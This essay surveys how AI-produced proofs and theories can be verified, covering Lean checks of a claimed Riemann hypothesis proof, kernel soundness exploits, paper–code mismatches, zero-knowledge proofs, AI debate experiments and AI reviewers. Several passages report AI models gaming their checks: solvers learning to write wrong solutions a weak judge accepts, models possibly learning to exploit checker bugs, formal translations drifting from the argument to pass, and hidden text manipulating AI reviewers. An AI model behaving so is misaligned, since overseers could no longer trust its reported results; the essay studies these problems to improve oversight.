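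Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people find out that they have one, and is not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, using a computer to find out does not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematicians had always relied on experience, since anyone who trusts a long hand calculation trusts the care and memory of the person who did it.

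The critics seem to be right that a valid argument is still a proof when it is too long for anyone to read. But Tymoczko had noticed a real change in what mathematicians get from a proof. A reader who surveys a proof learns that the theorem is true and usually also why, whereas a computer's check shows only that it is true.

Tymoczko's comparison with a laboratory instrument was especially apt in 1976, because Appel and Haken had written their programs for this one problem and nobody had proved the programs correct. That changed in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem, including its computer calculations, in the proof checker Coq. No person can survey Gonthier's proof either, but anyone who accepts it relies on Coq's small, general-purpose kernel, which many people had already used on unrelated theorems.

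### From Kepler to the classification

Thomas Hales also turned to computer checking after the referees of his proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up on certifying its calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* dates his project, Flyspeck, from January 2003 to August 2014. Hales and 21 colleagues divided the work between two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle, which checked every step. One group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

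AI has drastically cut the time it takes to write a formal proof. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom Math staff, wrote the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days.

The statement of the classification is much harder to check than that of Fermat's theorem, because most of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptions on its list, have no definition in Mathlib. According to Buzzard, Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

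A completed proof is good evidence against one kind of mistake in the definitions it uses, though this sounds circular. Suppose the library's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad. If one of the infinite families on the list accidentally included every finite group, the statement would be trivially true. Somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines, but they can concentrate on definitions that might be too broad.

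### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If this is true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, which follows Levent Alpöge's announcement, serious work on the Riemann hypothesis began on 6 October 2026. On 15 November he and Claude found the decisive combination of methods, and a day later they had a proof of a generalised version as well. On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page letter and 14 compressed archives, but no paper for mathematicians to read. The archives contained 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, which Understanding AI judged likely to be more than all the Lean code that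 people have ever written.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter at length, but the letter gives only hints of the argument. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's method for an easier, related problem that involves functions instead of numbers. Stepanov used a function that vanishes many times at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing repeatedly. Claude suggested imitating repeated vanishing with a very long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. A specialist can learn from this roughly where the proof comes from but cannot reconstruct it, and apparently Alpöge could not either. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as offering a complete argument "before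 having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

By September, mathematicians were in the habit of publishing Lean code to claim a theorem before writing a paper that explains it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The blog added that Tristan Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities began checking Alpöge's code at once and announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports how they tested the proof against four questions that Buzzard published eight days earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

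The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, so Alpöge and Claude could not have shaped it to suit their proof. It is a single line stating that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean still has to assign the function a value at that point.

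A reader also has to be sure that Mathlib's zeta function is the right one. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who knows some complex analysis can trust the definition without studying how it is constructed.

To make sure that Alpöge's code proved this statement and not a similar one, the communities wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, compared this file with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library, and the two matched exactly.

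Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran checkers that others had written independently of Lean. Nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped at five files that exceeded its step limit, but accepted them when he raised the limit. To further check the theorem's meaning, Sutherland also tested whether it could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

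Michael Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo describes a separate recheck of Alpöge's published archive in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein searched the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, compiled them all, listed the axioms and ran every file through Lean's kernel again. A second kernel, Nanoda, then checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) on which the results depend. None of these checks found an error. Rubinstein ran them with Claude Code, an agent built on the model that had helped find the proof. The pass or fail results came from the kernels, not from Claude, and the scripts are public, so a reader worried about a conflict of interest can run them without any AI.

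### A computer marking a computer

Hindustan Times responds to the worry that one machine is vouching for another by pointing out that Lean and Claude are very different kinds of software. Claude is statistical and can be wrong in ways nobody anticipates, whereas Lean's kernel applies fixed rules literally. Several people have also written versions of the kernel in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

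Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and says that he does not know OpenAI's results to be true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By John Hardwig's account of testimony, Friedman is right, since he has not checked the steps himself but has good reasons to think that somebody or something has. But a proof checker can be tested, unlike an ordinary authority. Friedman could rerun the check, or write and run his own kernel. If he read 17 million lines himself, he would surely make more mistakes than a kernel.

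Bugs are a more serious worry, and two were found in Lean's kernel within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July (Lean, 2026), this bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make the kernel accept a proof of anything, but it did not affect people who used comparator.

The other bug did. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture, which is still open, is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, will eventually give 1. Lean detected no gaps in the disproof, but it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain data types. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account by Lean's creator, Leonardo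 de Moura, of what followed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported it.

Nanoda did not share this bug. But according to Lean's release notes, Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda that others had only just reported and fixed. This weakens the argument from independent kernels. Suppose each of three kernels has a 1% chance of accepting a particular bad proof. If the proof is an honest mistake and the kernels' bugs are independent, the chance that all three accept it is about one in a million. But someone who is looking for bugs can find one in each kernel and combine them. AI developers often reward models for producing proofs that a checker accepts, so a model could learn to look for bugs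 without anyone intending it.

Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed a short, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the error to a fault in the function Lean uses to cut pieces out of text. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

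The checks on the Riemann proof guarded against such tricks by running on an inert export, a plain record of the proof's steps, so malicious code in the source files could do no harm. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. These guarantees assume that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound, because no checker can establish its own soundness without assuming something at least as strong. They do not cover a fault in the computer itself, but such a fault would have to recur on many different machines. It would also have been strange to wrap an exploit in 17 million lines, since a contradiction proves any theorem almost immediately. Six kernels later accepted a version of about 76,000 lines, which left far less room to hide an exploit. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong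 at "approximately zero", which seems reasonable.

### When the paper and the code differ

When AI-generated mathematics comes with both a written paper and Lean code, Lean's acceptance of the code does not show that the paper is correct, though readers may assume it does. OpenAI's release of October 2026 contained 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. According to Buzzard, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean verified the conjecture, but someone who saw the code beside the paper could easily think so. Lean has checked nothing in the papers without code, three of which have since been retracted because of a sign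 error.

Even when the code proves the right theorem, it may use a different argument from the one being translated. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT this faulty proof: p(x) factorises as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are non-negative, so their product is too. The factorisation is wrong, because it gives −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which does prove the theorem. When they asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, so Lean's acceptance of the code did not show that the original argument was sound.

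When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, the code predictably sometimes departs from the written argument. The model writes some code, runs the checker and revises the code until the checker accepts it, but nothing in that process tests whether the code still follows the argument. If the argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean code, and found a mismatch in a lemma about functions of two variables that repeat with period 1 in each. Let N be the operation that takes a function's rate of change in a certain fixed direction, and let N⁻¹F be the function, averaging zero, whose rate of change in that direction is F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The paper and the code then give these bounds, in which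 C and K are constants that may depend on m:

- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in the Lean code, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The code's bound is weaker than the paper's because it needs control over one more derivative of F. Any such F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, and undoing N can make a wave larger by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Each extra derivative of F that one can control reduces the bound on a wave's size by about the same factor. With four extra derivatives and one lost to N⁻¹, the sizes fall off like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which has a finite sum in two dimensions and gives the paper's bound. The Lean proof uses a series that falls off like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which is faster than necessary and requires a fifth derivative.

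The second mismatch they describe in detail is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper and the code give different formulas and derive them by different methods. They do not claim that the paper's versions are false, but Lean has not checked them, so a mathematician who wanted to use the sharper bound from the lemma would have to verify it in the ordinary way.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, while OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The functions have derivatives of every order, so losing one more evidently did no harm in the Lean proof.

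Such differences are common in formalisation generally and do not always indicate a mistake. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collected 4,076 differences between Lean code and its written sources from 171 projects, about 24 per project. The count excludes projects with incomplete code or wrongly formalised claims. Formalisers often have to depart from the text because a literal translation will not work in Lean, and the dataset is meant to help AI models anticipate where this will happen.

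Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can be guaranteed to translate every mathematical text faithfully. Written mathematics is sometimes ambiguous, and resolving the ambiguity can require solving arbitrarily hard problems, including some harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. This worst-case result does not prevent a careful reader from comparing one paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

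The practical difficulty is finding enough careful readers. Samantha Cole's *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (2026) reports that a group led by Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, found inconsistencies between papers and code in AI-assisted proofs from OpenAI and Axiom Math and in 29 others. The group built a system called HumanLean to produce code that people can compare with the paper. It formalised nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the papers were chosen at random, a system with mismatches in 28% of papers would still produce nine clean results about one time in twenty. HumanLean also makes its code easier to read by adding assumptions and results cited from elsewhere, and a kernel does not check what the code assumes.

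De Moura told Cole that mistakes in stating a problem are serious but that inconsistencies in the argument matter less when the theorem holds. This is right for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but an error in the written argument could mislead a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper and use its method on another problem.

### Theories about the world

A proof checker can be useful outside pure mathematics wherever a theory allows exact derivations. For example, Lean could certify that the simplest form of the 1957 theory of superconductivity implies a lower transition temperature for heavier isotopes, but not that a given metal satisfies the theory's assumptions. The derivation would pass the checker even though zirconium and ruthenium show almost no such effect, which the simplest form fails to predict because it treats the repulsion between electrons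 too crudely.

A formal derivation would settle whether the theory of ten million symbols implies a given prediction. Suppose the theory's author translated it into Lean and supplied a proof that it implies a transition at 90 kelvin for a certain copper oxide. Reviewers still could not follow the theory, but they could read the compound and the temperature at the end of the formal statement. If a laboratory then made a good sample and measured 70 kelvin, the author could no longer blame the discrepancy on a program that had miscalculated what the theory implies.

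If the author added the theory's principles to Lean as new axioms, the axioms might contradict one another, and Lean would then accept a proof that the copper oxide loses its resistance at 90 kelvin and an equally valid proof that it does so at 70. Reviewers who could not understand the axioms would have no obvious way to notice. The author could avoid this by building the theory entirely from definitions, which cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel could then certify that the defined quantity equals 90, but experiments would still have to test whether that is the temperature at which the copper oxide loses its resistance.

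## Interactive proofs, debate and AI reviewers

A proof checker needs the whole argument written out in a formal language. For many claims, nobody has written one, or the author will not release it. In the 1980s, computer scientists showed that a checker can sometimes check a claim without seeing the argument, by asking the author questions. *Zero Knowledge Proofs in Quantum Networks* (2026) describes the usual setting as an exchange between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with a modest amount. The verifier asks questions that nobody could keep answering correctly if the claim were false, so it does not need to follow how the prover reaches an answer.

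### Telling two networks apart

Suppose an author claims that two large networks differ in structure. A network here is a set of dots joined by lines, and two networks have the same structure if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, but their structures differ because only the ring is in one piece. In networks with thousands of dots, a checker may see no such difference. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to test the claim anyway:

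1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. The checker renames its dots at random and shows the author the scrambled copy.
3. The author says which network the copy came from.

If the structures differ, a powerful enough author can always tell which one was scrambled, by trying every renaming if necessary. If they are the same, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other, so the author can only guess. One correct answer proves little, but the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

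The checker ends up almost certain that the networks differ, without knowing where. The author's honesty doesn't matter. Mo's concern about AI systems that misreport their reasoning doesn't apply, because the checker never asks the author to explain it. The coin toss has to stay secret, though, because an author who could see it would never give a wrong answer, even if the networks were the same.

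### How far questioning can reach

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that two sets of claims, called IP and PSPACE, are the same (IP = PSPACE). IP contains the claims that a checker can confirm by questioning a powerful author, in a reasonable time and with a tiny chance of error. PSPACE contains the claims that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length.

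Some claims have no written proof of practical length. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a large board, an ordinary proof that the player to move can force a win might have to cover more lines of play than there are atoms in the universe. By Shamir's theorem, an author who knows that the player can force a win can convince a checker of this in a short exchange.

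The method relies on a technique for testing a claim about an enormous sum, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had devised shortly before. For example, let f(x, y) = 2xy + x + 1, and suppose an author claims that the values of f add up to 10 when x and y are each 0 or 1. They actually add up to 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8. Suppose also that the checker can work out f at one point but cannot do the sum.

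1. The checker asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 4x + 2, which gives 2 and 6, a total of 8. To defend 10, the author has to give a false one, such as 4x + 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 57. The author's formula gives 231, so the author must now defend the claim that f(57, 0) + f(57, 1) = 231. The true sum is 230.
3. The checker asks for f(57, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 114y + 58, which adds up to 230, so the author has to give another false one, such as 115y + 58.
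4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 20, and works out f(57, 20), which is 2,338. The author's formula gives 2,358.

Each false claim forces the author to make another, until the checker can test one directly. The author avoids detection only if a random number falls where the false line crosses the true one, and two different lines cross at most once. With 100 variables instead of two, the sum would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the exchange would take only 100 rounds. If the checker picked each number from a trillion possibilities, a false claim would survive with a probability of at most one in ten billion.

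The technique needs questions that the author cannot foresee. An author who knew the checker would ask about 57 could choose a false line that crosses the true one at 57, then answer every later question truthfully. The technique also needs an exactly defined claim, unlike "this theory explains superconductivity", because the checker has to evaluate f without help.

Similar ideas can make long proofs easier to check. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes probabilistically checkable proofs, which can convince a reader who sees only a few snippets. The proof's author rewrites a formal proof in a redundant form that spreads any error through much of the text, so a few random spot checks will probably find it. The referees of Thomas Hales's proof could not rely on spot checks, because an error in an ordinary proof can sit in a single step.

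### Convincing without revealing

An author can also convince a checker while keeping the method secret. Suppose the author wants to prove that network A can be turned into network B by renaming its nodes, without revealing the renaming. The author randomly renames A's nodes and shows the checker the result, C. The checker tosses a coin and asks for either the renaming that turns A into C or the one that turns B into C. An author who knows how to turn A into B can supply either. If A and B had different structures, C could match only one of them, and the author would fail at least half the time.

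The checker learns nothing about the secret, because the checker could have produced the same record alone by tossing the coin first and then scrambling the network the toss selected. More generally, *Geometry- and Topology-Informed Quantum Computing* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a protocol in which someone without the secret could simulate everything the checker sees.

Google researchers certified a withheld result in this way. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin within minutes, using fewer than half a million physical qubits (the machine's basic units), nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The researchers withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would run, because an attacker could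 use them. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof that they had a circuit for the main step, adding two points on a specific elliptic curve, with at most 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 2.7 million resource-intensive operations called Toffoli gates.

The proof certifies that the secret circuit gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. A standard procedure computed these inputs from the circuit itself, without a live checker, so the team could not pick convenient ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. If the circuit was wrong on 1% or fewer, those errors would make the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

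Readers can check the total gate count themselves. The whole attack takes 28 such additions, each with a table lookup that adds about 197,000 gates. This comes to about 81 million gates, within the claimed total of 90 million. The estimates of a runtime of minutes and half a million physical qubits depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover.

The certificate's reliability also depended on the program that checked the circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that the security company exploited bugs in that program to forge a proof of a circuit with no Toffoli gates. Google has fixed the bugs, which do not affect its scientific claims.

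Zero-knowledge proofs could be most useful for results that a demonstration can't confirm, such as the subtle speed-ups in code-breaking that Cryptography Engineering (2026) describes as hard to check. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding are of this sort, a company could in principle run a proof checker on a secret formal proof and publish a certificate that the checker accepted it. Experts would still have to read the theorem's statement.

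A similar certificate could cover the superconductor program if its author refused to release it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that proves a particular language model produced a particular reply. Checking a reply of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds, but producing replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as producing them without. A system like this could show laboratories that one unchanged program had made every prediction, but not that any prediction was right.

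### Debate in ordinary language

Few scientific arguments have the exact definitions that interactive proofs require. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate to extend the idea to arguments in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them.

The game of Hex shows why debate might work. A judge who knows only the rules cannot tell who has a winning position, but can find out by watching two perfect players finish the game. The judge sees only one of a vast number of possible lines of play, but can trust the result because each player had an incentive to pick the strongest moves. In a debate about a long argument, the opponent would likewise attack the weakest step, and the judge would need to examine only that step.

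Debate assumes that the opponent can find the weak step in an argument. A dishonest debater might offer a thousand-step argument with a mistake that neither side can locate, and an honest opponent could then say only that something must be wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to reduce the problem, but such arguments could be the norm for a theory that uses concepts no reader has.

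Prover–verifier games are meant to change how the author writes. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check, and also to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this method rewards readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. The method might produce a more readable theory of superconductors, but only if a theory that people could read exists.

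### What debate experiments have found

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer. An author answering a referee's questions is in much the same position.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about little-known science and technology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each, and judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The study involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the topic. These were the shares of correct choices:

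| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, individually | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate raised people's accuracy by about 16 points, to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But with roughly a hundred people in each experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Debate seems to have undone mistaken beliefs more than it taught people the answers. Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. When the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a mistaken belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate.

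In an experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy also rose after debate, from 63.2% to 70.1%, but fell after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference for the other two.

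In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the others, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a judge can check an objection such as "this code fails when the input is zero" but can only take "this solution is wrong" on trust. Adding rebuttals to a single critique brought no measurable improvement.

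A judge that is reliable in one debate may still fail against a system that has been trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding solutions that a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

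The team had to limit critiques to 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, the judge favoured long answers and the critic won almost every time by writing at length. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the debaters. A drawback of the limit is that some real objections take more than 150 words to explain.

### AI systems as reviewers

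An AI reviewer can also examine a paper without an opponent. Human referees found about a third or fewer of the errors that researchers planted in manuscripts. Gusev and Bernal Neira survey similar tests of machines. Automated verifiers caught nearly all the planted failures in how an experiment had run if they had the logs, but they caught a smaller share of mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents that reviewed student projects caught technical problems reliably but missed problems of interpretation and context.

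Another agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. These concerns are not confirmed errors. A checker may also miss mistakes even if its findings mostly hold up, as they did for Federico Bianchi and colleagues' checker. All these tests were of particular models, and later models may do better.

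Agreement with human experts is a poor measure of AI reviewers, because experts agree so little with one another. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that strong models matched people's preferences between answers more than 80% of the time, but the same models favoured longer answers and answers like their own. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that text hidden in a submission could manipulate AI reviewers.

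### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer with training similar to an AI author's will probably make similar mistakes, so it may approve the author's errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The panel's result implies that r is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a million judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

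Carro and colleagues found a similar effect when judges discussed a debate before deciding. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of the same model, but rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. In the uniform panels, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while the reverse happened in the mixed panels. The comparison is imperfect because the mixed panels also received different personas and included other models, some of which were more accurate to begin with.

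But a reviewer can be useful even if it is a copy of the author, because finding a mistake in a finished solution is a different task from avoiding it while writing. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, one model played both solver and critic, and the criticism still protected the judge. Elasky and colleagues also used the same model for both roles.

The two findings are consistent if they involve different kinds of mistakes. A copy can catch a slip, such as a dropped minus sign, because it will not usually make the same slip when it rereads the work. It is much less likely to catch a false belief that both copies learned in training. The experiments used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check, so they provide little evidence about false beliefs that a whole field might hold.

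### Questioning the superconductor theory

Reviewers who do not understand the superconductor theory could still ask its author some questions. In the nearest equivalent of the network game, a laboratory would make twenty pairs of similar compounds, in which only one of each pair superconducts above 50 kelvin. It would ask the author which is which before publishing its measurements. If chemists could not tell from the formulas, an author with a worthless program would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. Passing would therefore be evidence that the program works, but it would not support the theory attached to it.

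A critic could expose a contradiction in the theory. If one passage implies that some quantity rises under pressure and another implies that it falls, the critic can point to both, and a judge can see the conflict without knowing what the quantity is. The critic might also show that the program gives 20 kelvin for lead, which laboratories have measured at about 7.2, and the judge can check that too.

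An interactive proof could settle whether the theory implies the program's temperatures, but only if the author first states an exact rule for deriving the temperatures from the theory, because without one there is no definite claim to test.

Asking the author why a copper oxide superconducts at 90 kelvin would achieve little, because the author and any critic would both have to argue in the theory's own concepts. The judge would have only their word and no way to choose between them. A debate also could not correct a faulty published measurement that both sides had learned.

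## Out-of-sample prediction

Debate cannot correct a faulty measurement that both sides have learned, so someone has to take a new one. If the superconductor program predicts a temperature for a compound that nobody has made, it cannot have copied the answer from a published table. Statisticians call a prediction out-of-sample if the data it concerns played no part in building the model. It is also blind if its makers commit to it before any of them can know the outcome.

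Most scientists think successful out-of-sample predictions are better evidence than a good fit to old data, but philosophers have debated this since the 1840s.

### Fitting old data and predicting new data

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to risk being wrong. Einstein's general relativity did so by predicting that starlight passing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. Popper contrasted it with Freudian psychoanalysis, whose supporters could adjust their explanations to suit any behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he thought scientists could tentatively accept a theory that had survived its tests, but not that a successful prediction made the theory probable.

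Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to a series of theories. When scientists revise a theory to deal with an awkward result, the new version should make unexpected predictions, some of which should come true. By this standard, an author who blames a failed replication on grain size has made progress only if the revised program also predicts something new.

Popper and Lakatos counted a fact as new if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. But Einstein's 1915 explanation of an oddity in Mercury's orbit impressed astronomers even though they had known about the oddity for decades. Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact should count as new if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, and Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit to build his. Critics objected that a theory's standing should not depend on what its author had in mind. This is less of a problem for a computer program,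 whose author can list every measurement that went into it.

Other philosophers deny that prediction has any special value. John Stuart Mill thought it impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it. Those grounds add to the support from the data, but proposing the hypothesis first adds nothing. Colin Howson gave an example of data supporting a hypothesis built to fit them. If 300 of 1,000 tickets drawn from an urn with replacement are black, the data strongly support the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black.

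Howson's example works because there is only one number to find. Patrick Maher's coin example is closer to the case of an opaque theory. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and adds that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both predict heads for the 100th toss, and the same 99 results are available as evidence, but most people would trust only the second person. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the second person very probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange pointed out that the difference almost disappears if the results alternate between heads and tails, because anyone can see a pattern that extends to the next toss. Prediction therefore seems to matter most when people cannot see for themselves what connects the data.

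Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the advantage of prediction in a different way. Measurements contain errors, and a formula that follows them too closely fits the errors as well as the facts, which makes it worse at predicting new cases. This is called overfitting. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to allow for it, by estimating a model's predictive accuracy as

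log P(data | the model's best-fitting version) − k

where k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. Suppose the first term is −40 for a formula with 2 adjustable quantities and −32 for one with 15. The second formula fits better, but the scores are −42 and −47, so the first should predict better. Anyone who can calculate both scores has no need to know which author saw which data. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that it matters how an author built a theory only when others cannot make this comparison. A successful prediction is then evidence that the author did not overfit.

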